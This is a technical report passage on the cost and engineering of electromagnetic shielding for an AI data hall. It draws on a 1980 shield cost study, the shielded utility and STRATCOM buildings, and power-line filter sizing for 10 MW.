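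Nobody had measured the shielding of a whole building made this way. The floor was the biggest worry, because the pin heads stick up through any thin covering and the zinc might crack under heavy equipment or constant walking. AI racks would make this worse. A pin that hits a soft spot in the concrete can also go through the sheet and leave a hole. The engineers suggested the building might need a welded floor, for perhaps another $100,000.

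### What the shields cost

The estimates use Chicago prices from December 1979 and include 21% for the contractor's overhead and profit and a 5% contingency.

| Design | Construction | With inspection, tests and 20 years of upkeep | With a new building as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, external shield | $875,000 | $1,061,000 | $1,536,000 |
| New, internal shield | $910,000 | $1,096,000 | $1,571,000 |
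| Retrofit, interior walls removed | $1,455,000 | $1,641,000 | – |
| The same, block outer walls | $1,515,000 | $1,701,000 | – |
| Retrofit, interior walls kept | $1,750,000 | $1,936,000 | – |
| The same, block outer walls | $1,840,000 | $2,026,000 | – |
| New, pinned shield | $340,000 | $526,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the study's opening summary, new welded shields cost slightly more than $1 million and the pinned one about $525,000. Both figures include the same $186,000 for inspection, testing and two decades of upkeep. With those expenses included, the pinned shield costs 48% as much as the welded internal shield, but it costs only 37% as much to build.

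The unshielded building would cost $475,000, so the steel costs almost twice as much as the building it protects. That comparison leaves out the transmitters and computers. In an AI hall, the equipment is worth far more than the building, so shielding would cost much less relative to everything it protects.

For an AI hall, the price per unit of area is more useful. The next table covers construction only and treats the building as a plain box with 34,400 square feet of surface.

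| Design | Per sq ft of floor | Per sq ft of shield | Construction in 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, external shield | $73 | $25 | $3.9 million |
| New, internal shield | $76 | $26 | $4.1 million |
| Retrofit, interior walls removed | $121 | $42 | $6.5 million |
| Retrofit, interior walls kept | $146 | not comparable | $7.9 million |
| New, pinned shield | $28 | $10 | $1.5 million |

The last column multiplies the 1979 prices by 4.5, roughly the rise in the Construction Cost Index of the trade magazine Engineering News-Record, from a little over 3,100 at the end of 1979 to about 14,000 in 2025. The index is weighted heavily toward wages, which suits a job that is mostly labor, but it tracks the wages of ordinary construction workers rather than specialist welders. The converted prices could easily be wrong by a quarter.

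A plain box also understates how much steel the internal shield needs. The pinned version uses 1,808 sheets, which would cover about 45,600 square feet after subtracting the overlaps. That is about a third more than a plain box, because the steel also goes around columns and beams and into the entry vault, the storage room and the vestibule. Over this larger area, the welded internal shield costs $20 per square foot in 1979 prices, or about $970 per square meter today, compared with about $1,280 using the plain-box area. At these rates the reference hall's 1,800 m² shield would cost roughly $2 million, excluding the equipment that carries power and heat through it.

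### Where the money goes

Ironworkers on the building site account for $434,360 of the internal shield's $718,505 direct cost, or 60%, before the contractor's margin. They would need 25,357 hours, about a year's work for 13 people. Ironworkers in the workshop account for another 13%, and all the shielding materials for 21%. For the external shield, site ironwork makes up 73%.

These hours include both hanging and welding the sheets, but a comparison with the pinned design shows that much of the work is in the seams. The pinned design covers the same surfaces, yet crews would need only about 4,100 hours to position and pin the sheets, clean the joints and spray the zinc. The comparison somewhat favors the pinned design, because IIT Research Institute estimated its labor in less detail. Even if the pinned design took twice the estimated hours, the welded design would still take three times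 as long.

An AI company should therefore worry more about the supply of good welders than about the price of steel. If site ironworkers' pay rose by 10%, the direct cost of the internal shield would go up by 6%, while a 10% rise in material prices would add 2%. Larger sheets, fewer corners and more welding in the factory would save money, because they leave less seam to weld on site.

### Retrofit against new construction

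The first retrofit costs 60% more than the internal shield for a new building, although its site ironwork is slightly cheaper, at $414,300 rather than $434,360. The extra money pays for demolition and for new wiring, plumbing, ducts, air conditioning and partitions, since the engineers doubted that much of the old equipment would be worth reinstalling.

Keeping the interior walls raises the cost of site ironwork to $579,920. The builders still have to replace the ceilings and nearly all the services, so they save only the shell and the partitions, which are the cheap parts.

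A company would do better to construct a new building than to retrofit an existing one. A new building with an internal shield costs $1,571,000, including upkeep. The cheaper retrofit costs $1,641,000, excluding the price of the existing building. The gap would probably be wider for an AI hall, because its power and cooling equipment costs much more to remove and reinstall than that of a 400 kW command building.

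Later estimates also favor early planning, though they put the costs much lower. *Costs for Hardening against Attacks*, a vendor's information sheet on electromagnetic attacks, quotes one source that puts protection at 3–4% of costs if designers include it from the start and 10–20% as a retrofit. A second source gives 5–10% and more than 30%, respectively. The sheet does not specify what the total includes or how many decibels of shielding the protection provides, so the percentages are not a sound basis for a budget.

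### What the estimate leaves out

The price covers the entry vault's steel walls, but its largest omission is the filters, surge arresters and circuit breakers inside the vault. A planner could treat this equipment as a separate and fairly modest purchase for a 400 kW building, but not for a 10 MW hall.

The study also assumes that the building has no water-cooled computers. All the pipes, ducts and conduits that cross the shield cost $29,500, about 4% of the direct cost of the internal design. That share would be far too low for the reference hall, which sends 8.5 MW of heat out through pipes.

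The estimate also omits land, taxes, architects' and engineers' fees, and fire protection. The inspection budget includes nothing for repairing bad seams because IIT Research Institute had no information on how often they occur. Welding is the largest cost, so repairs could add a good deal to the total. Redoing 5% of the site ironwork on the internal shield, for example, would add about $22,000 to the direct cost.

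### Twenty years of upkeep

Of the $186,000 for looking after the shield, $43,500 pays for inspection during construction and the first tests, in which engineers trace the seams with a probe and then measure with antennas. The other $142,500 pays for looking after it over 20 years of use.

| Upkeep over 20 years | Cost |
|---|---|
| Weekly door inspections | $10,000 |
| Monthly door cleaning | $20,000 |
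| Door tests, twice a year | $16,000 |
| Two main-entrance doors, replaced after 5, 10 and 15 years | $15,000 |
| Emergency-exit door and two vault doors, replaced after 10 years | $7,500 |
| Two sliding cargo doors, replaced after 5, 10 and 15 years | $42,000 |
| Spot checks of the whole shield, twice a year | $32,000 |
| **Total** | **$142,500** |

Doors take up 78% of the budget. A hinged shielded door closes against rows of springy metal fingers, which wear and collect dirt. The sliding doors press their seals shut with compressed air and cost $7,000 each to replace, compared with $2,500 for a hinged one.

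The upkeep total looks low because it is based on $10 an hour for routine inspection and testing, although the same study uses $30 an hour for inspecting welds. At $30 an hour, upkeep would come to about $300,000. The total also includes weekly and monthly work on only five of the building's seven doors.

IIT Research Institute used this budget, which has no line for seam repairs, for every design, including the pinned one. Continuous welds may well last 20 years without maintenance, but 6.4 km of sprayed zinc seems much less likely to. The pinned shield's advantage over its lifetime is therefore probably smaller than estimated.

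### Welded or bolted today

Experience since 1980 has favored welded shields. *Design and Specification Process*, a chapter in a 1990 US Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet, reports that bolted and riveted shields do not meet requirements above 50 dB in practice, despite manufacturers' claims. These shields are cheaper to buy, but the Corps found that maintenance makes them more expensive than welded ones over time. It still recommends them for laboratories and low-level TEMPEST rooms.

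The US military's current templates for building contracts divide the work in much the same way. Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026) recommends bolted panels for rooms that need 50 dB of shielding for a short service life, and forbids foil in them because it is too fragile. The supplier must provide two spare gaskets for every one installed. Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011) sets a default of 100 dB up to 10 GHz. It also warns that a sheet thick enough to block the signal may be too thin to weld without warping or burning through, as the 1980 engineers discovered.

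This is hard to reconcile with NSA 94-106, since many enclosures built to that 100 dB specification are modular. The likely explanation is that a new bolted room can pass its first test with clean, tight joints, then lose performance as the bolts loosen and the metal corrodes. A buyer considering one should ask for measurements from rooms in use for ten years.

Both templates are for rooms under 50 m², a twelfth of the reference hall's floor area. Builders of larger rooms must consult the Navy's engineers before starting. In May 2026 the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications (2026) gained a section on radio-frequency shielding for fixed facilities, which would be the natural starting point for an AI hall.

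The companion template for pulse protection, Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026), describes only welded steel and leaves expansion joints in large shields to the designer. An unrestrained steel floor 30 m long grows by about 7 mm when it warms by 20°C, so the designer of an AI hall would have to decide whether the welds and anchors can withstand the strain.

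For complex or very large projects, the same template suggests that the contractor first build a steel cube eight feet on each side, using the welds and penetrations planned for the real shield, and test it for leaks. The cube's surface area would be only 2% of the reference hall's, so a contractor who has never welded a 100 dB room could make mistakes on it at little cost.

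## Two large shielded buildings: a utility control center and the STRATCOM headquarters

The 1980 command building was only a design. Two newer buildings give better evidence of whether contractors can build a large shield and bring megawatts of power into it. One belongs to a public utility and has a 6.5 MW power supply. The other is the headquarters of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the country's nuclear forces. The headquarters ran more than two years late, though its large steel shield was not necessarily the cause.

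### A public utility's building

ETS-Lindgren's *Case Study Public Utility*, a 2023 brochure, describes a two-story building of about 84,000 square feet (7,800 m²). The utility's managers worried about electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, and about criminals or terrorists who might disrupt its computers with a transmitter hidden in a suitcase or carried by a drone.

The shield has walls of modular steel-clad panels and a floor of welded steel plates. Welding matters most in the floor because the floor is hard to reach once the building is in use. Installers also welded stainless-steel drain tubes to the plates so that no underground opening would need repair later.

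The panel walls are surprising, given the US Army Corps of Engineers' experience that bolted shields don't meet requirements above 50 dB. ETS-Lindgren reports that the building met or exceeded the 80 dB military pulse standard, MIL-STD-188-125. The company tested the components in a laboratory, checked fasteners and welds during assembly, and measured the shield again after the surrounding construction was finished. A team from the Little Mountain Test Facility, a government-owned laboratory in Utah that Boeing manages, then did what the brochure calls "modified" MIL-STD-188-125 testing.

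ETS-Lindgren doesn't explain the modification or give any readings in decibels, the owner's name, the construction date or the cost. The heading places the building in Cedar Park, Texas, where the company is also based. This information comes from a supplier's sales literature, and a report from the owner or its regulator would be much stronger evidence. The size and type of construction are easy to believe, but the attenuation is less certain, especially once the panel joints have aged.

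The power supply is the most useful detail for an AI company. Filters protect the 6.5 MW service (65% of the reference hall's capacity) and every security, fire-protection and communication line. Other openings let in air for radiators and ventilation, and heat-resistant waveguides carry exhaust from 2.5 MW engine generators. The generators are probably inside the shield, since their exhaust has to cross it, which makes sense for a utility that needs them to survive a pulse. An AI company concerned only about leaked signals could put its generators outside the shield and avoid the exhaust openings.

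### A steel box inside a headquarters

STRATCOM's new headquarters is at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. *USSTRATCOM's new home nears completion* (Hignight, 2018), an Army news article, gives its size as 916,000 square feet (85,000 m²), which is 11 times the size of the utility building. Most accounts of the project quote this figure, but it isn't the area inside the shield.

The pulse shield surrounds the Global Operation Center, which the design firm HDR treated as a building within the building, according to the firm's project page, *USSTRATCOM Command and Control Facility*. The resident engineer told Hignight that the builders had essentially put a three-story building inside a steel box inside a foundation.

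Kiewit, which built the headquarters in a joint venture, lists TEMPEST and HEMP protection among the building's features. At least part of the building therefore has some defense against eavesdropping, but Kiewit doesn't specify how much of the building is protected or how many decibels of attenuation the protection provides at any frequency.

None of these companies gives the shielded floor area or the electrical load, and neither does the Defense Department Office of Inspector General's 2018 audit, *U.S. Strategic Command Facility Construction Project*. The audit gives an area of 14,000 square feet (1,300 m²) for the old operations center in the 1957 headquarters. The new center is probably larger, because it has three stories and the contract changes refer to data centers inside the pulse-protected area.

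This arrangement would suit an AI hall because the outer building keeps the weather off the steel and the shield encloses only the equipment that needs it. If the designers leave a gap between the building and the shield, inspectors can also reach the shield's outer face, which they could not do in the 1980 design because the steel lined the concrete.

### $617 million or $1.3 billion

Published costs for the headquarters differ by a factor of two because only the higher figure includes the building's contents. Hignight gives $617 million for construction. In *Team Tackles Premier Strategic Deterrence Platform*, Treff, an Air Force officer who worked on the network installation, gives $1.3 billion for construction and contents.

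| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Construction | $617.1 million |
| Equipment and furnishings | $542.0 million |
| Security contract | $54.1 million |
| Design | $44.7 million |
| Information technology and communications | $35.8 million |
| Parking | $9.5 million |
| Demolition | $3.3 million |
| **Total** | **$1,306.5 million** |

The construction budget began at $564 million. The contract was for $524.4 million, and the rest covered the Corps of Engineers' fee, a contingency fund and demolition. Congress later approved another $37 million and then $16.1 million, which raised the budget by a total of 9.4%.

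The DoD Office of Inspector General does not give a separate figure for the shield in either total. Construction averages $674 per square foot, but most of that space may well be ordinary offices, so the average is not useful for pricing a shielded hall.

By March 2018 the Air Force had committed $15.7 million more than planned to the security contract, an increase the auditors attribute to the project's delays. An AI company that needs guards and background checks on its building site would also pay extra for every month of delay.

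### Why the headquarters was late

Construction was originally due to finish in February 2016. Two years later, the Corps of Engineers expected to finish in August 2018, a delay of 29 months.

The budget was wrong before construction began. STRATCOM's planners prepared it without the Corps or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which advises the military on protection against nuclear and other attacks. They also assumed that most of the building would be above ground. STRATCOM later decided to put two levels below ground, and the budget never fully reflected the extra excavation.

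In November 2011, four bidders submitted prices about $200 million above the government's estimate of $538 million. Officials cut the building to 84% of its planned floor area, then awarded the contract before the designers had finished redrawing the building, with a contingency of only 1.1% instead of the usual 5 to 6%.

Corrections to the drawings soon used up the money. The floor decks, for example, didn't meet the rules for preventing progressive collapse, in which the failure of one part of a structure brings down much of the rest. The government expected the repair to cost about $380,000, but it cost $4.8 million and added 59 days.

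The auditors give these figures for the main delays:

| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| Late award of the contract | 6 months |
| Leaks in the retaining wall around the excavation | 3 months |
| Mold in air ducts | 4–6 months |
| Disputes over paperwork for a cable tray | 2 months |
| Fire in an air duct | Almost 2 months |
| Shortage of skilled workers | 10 months |

They also list two floods, without estimating how long each delayed the work. The figures are rough. The audit's chronology puts the mold delay at eight months and adds two months for ducts that came down because of faulty hangers. Neither the list nor the chronology includes the shield as a cause of delay.

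### Was the shield to blame?

In May 2016, the filters that protect the shielded area against pulses "failed at a high rate" during an inspection, and the head of the Corps' Omaha district gave the contractor two weeks to produce a repair plan. The DoD Office of Inspector General doesn't give the number of filters, the fault or the cost of the repair, and it doesn't attribute any of the delay to them. The failures still matter to an AI company because its hall would depend on filters that carry far more current than those in an ordinary secure office.

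The contract changes are the best evidence on cost. The auditors list building changes with a net value of $37.0 million. Those that mention pulse protection total about $2.9 million, or 8%, and much of that has little to do with the shield. The largest item, $844,000, paid for extra communication conduits that STRATCOM requested for the protected data centers. Others covered smoke control and foundation piers. Two relate more directly to the shield: $719,000 for the details of catwalk penetrations and $445,000 for hardening the power feeds to the cooling towers.

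Another change, for the utilities of a TEMPEST vault, cost $357,000 and extended the contract by 47 days. This is the clearest sign that protection against eavesdropping affected the schedule. The change may not have delayed the whole building by 47 days, because other work was running even later.

The auditors left out most changes worth less than $150,000, so some shield repairs could be missing. The changes they reviewed, including $40.7 million for power and security equipment from other budgets, account for $77.7 million of the $80.1 million net value of all changes to the contract. A large missing repair cost is therefore unlikely, although savings could hide some extra costs in the remaining $2.4 million. The contractor's two claims in litigation concerned the drywall finish and the mold, not the shield.

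The shield was therefore at most a minor cause of the overruns, but it may still have been expensive. Contract changes cover only what the client pays beyond the agreed price, so an expensive shield that the contractor had priced correctly would not appear among them. The auditors also finished before the building was complete, so they could not have reported any problems in the shield's final tests.

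Some of the more ordinary accidents would be worse in an AI hall. In April 2017, a copper pipe joint failed and released 9,000 gallons (34 m³) of water onto a generator for the pulse-protected area, destroying its alternator. The following January, a worker replacing a valve cut into a live pipe, and water sprayed equipment racks for about ten minutes. The reference hall would have much more pipework close to its racks, and its welded steel floor would hold any water that didn't drain. If the drains failed, 34 m³ would cover the 600 m² floor to a depth of almost 6 cm.

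The fire began when a welder working on supports for security bars inside a duct ignited cardboard left there. A welded shield requires far more welding than a few bars do, so builders would be wise to finish as much of the welding as possible before installing ducts, insulation and cables.

The site needed 1,200 to 1,400 workers but never had more than 900, partly because another large construction project nearby was competing for them. The auditors mention drywall installers rather than welders, but an AI company building several data centers in one region could easily cause a similar shortage by making its own projects compete for workers.

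### Factory-built modules

A company could avoid much of the site work by ordering a finished shield from a factory. The manufacturer Armag's *Shielded Facility FAQ* lists transportable buildings of about 60 to 5,000 square feet (6 to 465 m²), with quarter-inch steel walls, that can come with filters, waveguides, cooling and equipment racks already installed. Factory welders work indoors and can repair a bad seam before the building leaves, which should reduce the labor costs that dominated the 1980 estimate.

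The reference hall, at 600 m², is too large for one of these modules. Two modules, each measuring 15 × 20 × 6 m, would provide the same floor area with 2,040 m² of shield instead of 1,800 m². The 13% increase in steel is modest, but the extra crossings are a more serious drawback, as they are with individually shielded racks. Links between modules would pass through two shields, and each module would need its own doors, pipes and power filters. Two modules could work well for running finished models, where small groups of racks can operate independently, but they are less attractive for a training run that uses all 75 racks together.

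Armag advertises 20 dB of attenuation as a baseline and offers more for specialized uses, so a buyer who needs TEMPEST-grade shielding would have to order it specially. It also builds to the military pulse standards. A module near the upper size limit, at 15 m wide, can't travel by road in one piece. If it arrives in sections, someone has to close the seams between them on site, and the factory's test results don't cover those seams.

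### Size and power density

The utility building is the better comparison for the reference hall because we know its floor area and power supply, but not STRATCOM's shielded area or load.

| | Utility building | Reference hall |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 7,800 m² | 600 m² |
| Power supply | 6.5 MW | 10 MW |
| Power per m² of floor | 0.8 kW | 16.7 kW |
| Area of shield | About 10,300 m² | 1,800 m² |
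| Power per m² of shield | About 0.6 kW | 5.6 kW |

The shield area for the utility building is an estimate that assumes a square building 10 m high, with two equal floors and a shield around all of it. ETS-Lindgren also supplied filters for electrical loads "outside of the protected volume", so the shield may enclose somewhat less than the whole building. The 6.5 MW figure is the capacity of the power service, which is usually more than a building draws.

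Size should not be a serious obstacle to shielding an AI hall. If ETS-Lindgren's account is even roughly right, builders have already shielded several times the reference hall's floor area and tested the shielding. STRATCOM's three-story steel box supports the same conclusion, although its exact dimensions are unknown. The hall would also need only a modest increase in power, to about one and a half times the capacity of the utility's filtered supply.

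The reference hall has 20 times as much power per square meter of floor as the utility building and about nine times as much per square meter of shield. STRATCOM's headquarters is unlikely to come closer to the hall's power density. Treff counts 1,800 communications racks and cabinets in the project, 24 times as many as in the reference hall. Even at a generous 5 kW each, they would draw 9 MW in total, or about 0.1 kW per square meter averaged across the building. The shielded data centers would have a higher power density than that average, but a communications rack draws far less than the 133 kW of an AI rack in the reference hall.

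Higher power density leaves less room in the shield for openings. The utility could spread its filters, vents and pipes over a large area of steel and remove much of its heat with ordinary ventilation. The reference hall must fit openings for 10 MW of electricity and 10 MW of heat into less than a fifth as much steel. Each opening needs a tight joint, and the shield as a whole must still provide 100 dB of attenuation up to 10 GHz. There is no measurement from either building of a shield under those conditions.

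## Bringing ten megawatts of power through the shield

Manufacturers sell filters that could carry the reference hall's 10 MW if the power enters at 480 V. The hall needs at least eleven large sets, and many more to provide spares and allow for distorted current.

### Why a cable needs a filter

A power cable inside the hall picks up the racks' emissions, and the racks' power supplies also put high-frequency noise directly onto it. If the cable leaves through a plain hole, it carries these signals outside and radiates them. Narrowing the hole doesn't help, because a tube with a wire in it has no cutoff frequency below which it blocks signals. Welding the cable's metal sheath to the wall doesn't help either, because the signals travel on the conductors inside the sheath.

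*Electrical Filters* (Parsons and Jephcott, 2017), a set of slides from the filter manufacturer MPE, puts the main range for conduction along wiring below 30 MHz, because copper lines weaken higher-frequency signals. But the first few meters of cable outside the wall can still radiate them, so a filter for a TEMPEST room has to work up to 10 GHz.

### Inside the filter

A power-line filter sends mains current and radio-frequency current along different paths. A coil in series with the conductor has an impedance of $2\pi fL$, which rises with frequency. A capacitor from the conductor to the metal case has an impedance of $1/(2\pi fC)$, which falls with frequency. Mains current passes easily through the coil, and little of it flows through the capacitor. The coil strongly impedes radio-frequency current, and most of what gets past it flows through the capacitor into the case.

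With nothing connected to its output, one coil and one capacitor pass this fraction of the voltage:

$$\left|\frac{V_{out}}{V_{in}}\right| = \frac{1}{\left|1-(2\pi f)^2LC\right|}$$

For a coil of 10 microhenries (µH) and a capacitor of 100 microfarads (µF), the formula gives:

| Frequency | Impedance of coil | Impedance of capacitor | Voltage passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | 0.004 Ω | 27 Ω | 100% |
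| 1 kHz | 0.06 Ω | 1.6 Ω | 104% |
| 14 kHz | 0.9 Ω | 0.1 Ω | 15% (17 dB loss) |
| 140 kHz | 9 Ω | 0.01 Ω | 0.13% (58 dB loss) |
| 1 MHz | 63 Ω | 0.002 Ω | 0.0025% (92 dB loss) |

Each filter component adds roughly 20 dB of loss for every tenfold rise in frequency. A common design, the pi filter, has a capacitor on each side of a coil. Manufacturers connect several stages in series to reach 100 dB at 14 kHz.

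Real components stop behaving this way at high frequencies. The wire leads of an ordinary capacitor act as small coils, and above a certain frequency they block the current that the capacitor should divert. Good filters therefore use feedthrough capacitors, in which the power conductor runs through the middle of the capacitor and the outer terminal joins the metal wall all the way around. Even these can resonate somewhere between a few hundred kilohertz and a few megahertz. Naval Facilities Engineering Command warns that the resonance can cause a sharp dip in the filter's performance, and that a test at a few fixed frequencies may miss it. A buyer should therefore ask for a continuous frequency sweep.

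A filter's case matters as much as its components, because signals would pass through the air between the incoming and outgoing wires if they shared one compartment. A facility filter therefore has two compartments separated by a metal plate, and the filter units connect one side to the other. From 1 to 10 GHz, the can itself provides part of the protection by acting as a waveguide below cutoff.

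### Why 100 dB on paper may be 70 dB in the wall

To measure insertion loss, a technician compares a test signal with and without the filter in the circuit. The standard US test, MIL-STD-220, uses a 50-ohm source and load, which makes capacitors look more effective than they are in real wiring. The 100 µF capacitor alone would give a calculated 47 dB at 14 kHz with a 50-ohm source and load, but only 8 dB if each were half an ohm. Naval Facilities Engineering Command reported in 1988 that some installed filters provided 20 to 30 dB less than their specified 100 dB between 14 kHz and several megahertz.

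Load current can further reduce a filter's insertion loss. It magnetizes the iron or ferrite core of each coil, and a core near saturation adds little inductance. The filter then starts to work only at a higher frequency. This effect doesn't appear in an unloaded test, so the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications call for measurements at 20%, 50% and 100% of full current.

They also distinguish "W" filters, which manufacturers test under load only from 100 kHz to 20 MHz, from "X" filters, which must also perform at full load below 100 kHz and usually weigh two to three times as much. Both are ordinary catalog items, listed in TE Connectivity's *Corcom Facility EMI Filters Product Guide* (2019). An AI hall would need "X" filters if its specification starts at 14 kHz.

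Manufacturers avoid saturation in two ways. Some wind all the conductors of a circuit on a single core, so that the magnetic fields of the outgoing and returning currents cancel. This filter is small and efficient but depends on all the current returning through the same unit, so MPE warns installers not to ground the neutral on the load side or join it to neutrals from other sources. Others give each conductor its own coil on a core with an air gap, which makes the filter bulkier but lets it tolerate unequal currents.

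A filter sold for pulse protection may not suit a TEMPEST room. EPCOS's *Filters for power lines with HEMP-Protection according to MIL-STD 188-125-1* (2024) describes units whose blocking range starts at 110 kHz, which leaves their attenuation from 14 to 110 kHz unspecified.

### How many filters the hall needs

The current depends on the voltage at which power crosses the shield. For three-phase alternating current (AC) it is $P/(\sqrt{3}\,V)$ in each phase, and for direct current (DC) it is $P/V$. If the racks draw current in step with the voltage, 10 MW comes to:

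| Supply | Current |
|---|---|
| 480 V, three-phase AC | 12,000 A per phase |
| 13.8 kV, three-phase AC | 420 A per phase |
| 800 V DC | 12,500 A |

The largest 480 V filter with published dimensions is in ETS-Lindgren's *EMP/HEMP Power Line Filters* (2026). It has four lines (three phases and a neutral), rated at 1,250 A each. Holland Shielding's *High performance power line filters 8020* (2026) mentions 1,600 A in its introduction, but the largest filter in its table is a four-line, 1,200 A unit. An undated MPE brochure gives a range of 5 to 2,400 A for power-line filters.

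Some of the figures missing for large filters are available for smaller ones. LCR Electronics' *FH Series HEMP/EMP Protection Filters* (2013) covers models up to 400 A, and Holland Shielding's *Ultra high-performance filter for the highest shielding demands* gives the heat loss of a 150 A unit.

| Filter | Lines and current | Voltage | Height × width × depth | Weight | Heat at full load | Capacitor current |
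|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS-Lindgren | 4 × 1,250 A | 277/480 V | 3.05 × 2.54 × 0.51 m | 907 kg | – | – |
| Holland Shielding 8020 | 4 × 1,200 A | 250/440 V | 1.80 × 0.93 × 0.28 m | – | – | 7 A |
| EPCOS | 2 × 500 A | 250/440 V | – | – | 125 W | 4.4 A |
| LCR Electronics | 4 × 400 A | 277/480 V | 1.52 × 1.17 × 0.30 m | – | – | – |
| Holland Shielding 8010 | 4 × 150 A | 277/480 V | 1.48 × 0.37 × 0.18 m | – | 270 W | 9 A |

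None of these manufacturers publishes a price on its data sheet, so a buyer would need quotations.

At 1,200 A per filter, the hall needs at least eleven three-phase sets without redundancy. Ten sets of 1,250 A filters would carry the load at 96% of their rating. If the racks' power supplies distort the current substantially, the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications advise using filters at only half their rating, which would require 21 of the 1,200 A sets. Modern server power supplies usually cause little distortion, so the designer may be able to justify a smaller reduction, but only with measurements from the actual racks.

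ETS-Lindgren's large filter has more than eight times the volume of Holland Shielding's. Eleven ETS-Lindgren cabinets side by side would take up 28 m of the hall's 30 m wall, and they are just over 3 m tall, so two tiers would not quite fit under a 6 m ceiling. Eleven of Holland Shielding's would take up 10 m of the wall. ETS-Lindgren includes pulse protection, which Holland Shielding sells as an extra, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference in size.

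The specifications of Holland Shielding's smaller unit need checking before anyone designs a wall around it. The company cites MIL-STD-285 for the unit's 100 dB figure, but that standard is a test for shielded rooms, not filters. In April 2026 Holland Shielding rated the same series for 480 V, but by July it had lowered the rating to 440 V. ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Commercial and Defense Tempest Powerline Filters* gives a clearer specification of at least 100 dB from 14 kHz to 40 GHz in a 50-ohm system, with or without load.

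Heat is a minor problem. Scaled to 10 MW, the EPCOS units would lose about 5 kW and the 150 A units about 16 kW, which is about 1% of the heat the hall's air already has to remove. Voltage drop is also small. LCR Electronics and Holland Shielding both promise less than 1%, and the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications allow 2%. Most of the drop is across the coils' inductance, which wastes little energy.

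### Eleven circuits instead of one

ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Solutions for Data Centers* suggests connecting filters in parallel for supplies above 1,200 A, but the filters may share the current unevenly. CIE's *Ground-breaking MIL-STD single-line 1200A HEMP filters from MPE avoid overheating*, a trade-magazine notice about an MPE product, warns that a filter with 10% less resistance than the others will carry 10% too much current and produce 21% more heat. If it fails, the remaining filters have to carry its share, and they may fail one after another.

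MPE was selling an alternative to parallel filters, and its figures make the danger look somewhat worse than it is. The 10% overload is about right for ten filters in parallel, but with two filters it would be 5%. The 21% compares the overloaded filter's heat with its own heat at the rated current. Because its resistance is lower, it would produce only about 9% more heat than a normal filter carrying the rated current. Still, the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications require parallel filters to share current within 5% of the average.

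The hall can avoid this problem because its load is already divided among 75 racks. Nine of the eleven filters could each feed seven racks, and the other two could feed six each. Seven racks draw about 1,120 A, which is within the rating of a 1,200 A filter. The circuits never join inside the shield, so load cannot shift from one filter to another, and a filter failure stops at most seven racks instead of the whole hall.

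### The current that the capacitors draw

A filter's capacitors draw current from the mains even when the racks are off:

$$I = 2\pi fCV$$

Holland Shielding's 1,200 A filter draws 7 A per phase at 220 V and 50 Hz, which implies a capacitance of about 100 µF. At the 277 V and 60 Hz used in the United States, the same capacitance would draw 10.6 A per phase, or 117 A per phase for eleven filters. This current consumes almost no energy, because the capacitors return the energy they take in during each cycle, but it causes three problems.

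**Ground-fault protection.** The capacitors connect the live conductors to the grounded case, so some current leaks to ground. In a balanced three-phase supply the three leakage currents nearly cancel, and Holland Shielding lists only 0.18 A for the same filter. That is still six times the 30 mA that trips a typical residual-current breaker, which protects people from electric shock. Single-phase circuits have no such cancellation, and Parsons and Jephcott give a leakage of 1.8 A for a 32 A TEMPEST filter.

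Holland Shielding therefore rules out 30 mA breakers upstream of its filters but allows them on the load side, where the leakage current doesn't pass through them. The large feeders need ground-fault relays with a higher threshold. The designer also has to allow for the loss of one phase, because the leakage currents in the other two would no longer cancel. In the reference hall, losing a phase would send 117 A to ground through eleven healthy filters.

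**Power factor** is the ratio of useful power to the product of voltage and current. The capacitors draw a current that leads the voltage and stays the same when the racks draw less power, so the power factor is worst when the hall is nearly idle. This could be a problem for backup generators, many of which have trouble controlling their voltage when the current leads it.

**Resonance.** The filters' capacitors can resonate with the inductance of the supply transformers and amplify distortion in the mains. Transformers with a total capacity of 12 MVA and an impedance of 6%, for example, could deliver 200 MVA into a short circuit. If the filters' coils are ignored, the resonant frequency is then about 60 Hz times the square root of the ratio of 200 MVA to the capacitors' reactive power.

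| Capacitor current, as share of 1,200 A rating | Reactive power, eleven filters | Power factor at 10 MW | Power factor at 1 MW | Resonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (Holland Shielding's filter) | 0.1 Mvar | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,700 Hz |
| 10% | 1.1 Mvar | 0.99 | 0.67 | 810 Hz |
| 30% | 3.3 Mvar | 0.95 | 0.29 | 470 Hz |

The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications allow a filter's capacitors to draw up to 30% of its rated current. ETS-Lindgren promises less than 10%, measured at 250 V and 50 Hz. Ordinary three-phase rectifiers produce distortion at 300, 420, 660 and 780 Hz, so the 10% filter would resonate very close to one of these frequencies and the 30% filter fairly close to another. If a buyer specifies only a higher insertion loss, the manufacturer may use larger capacitors, which can make the resonance problem worse. The buyer should also specify a limit on capacitor current.

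Distortion stresses capacitors even without resonance, because their current rises with frequency. One volt of ripple at 20 kHz across 100 µF drives about 13 A, more than the 277 V mains does. EPCOS warns that resonances can overload a filter enough to destroy its housing.

### Low voltage, medium voltage or direct current

The figures so far assume transformers outside the shield and filters at 480 V. This layout keeps the transformers' heat, noise and maintenance out of the hall, but 33 phase conductors must cross the shield, plus eleven neutrals if the circuits have them.

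At 13.8 kV, one set of three conductors could carry the whole load. A filter for this voltage looks possible in principle. A 700 µH coil and a 1.4 µF capacitor would give almost the same filtering as the low-voltage pair in the example above. The capacitor would draw about 4 A, and the coil would drop about 1.4% of the phase voltage. However, the capacitor would have to withstand 8,000 V to ground continuously, and the maker would have to develop and test a new feedthrough design.

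Such a filter does not appear to be a catalog product. Siemens' *Medium-voltage surge arresters* covers arresters for these voltages, but they divert lightning and switching surges and do not weaken faint signals. A medium-voltage hall would also need transformers inside the shield, along with floor space and fire protection for them and doors large enough to bring in replacements. If the transformers lost 1% of the power, they would add 100 kW of heat.

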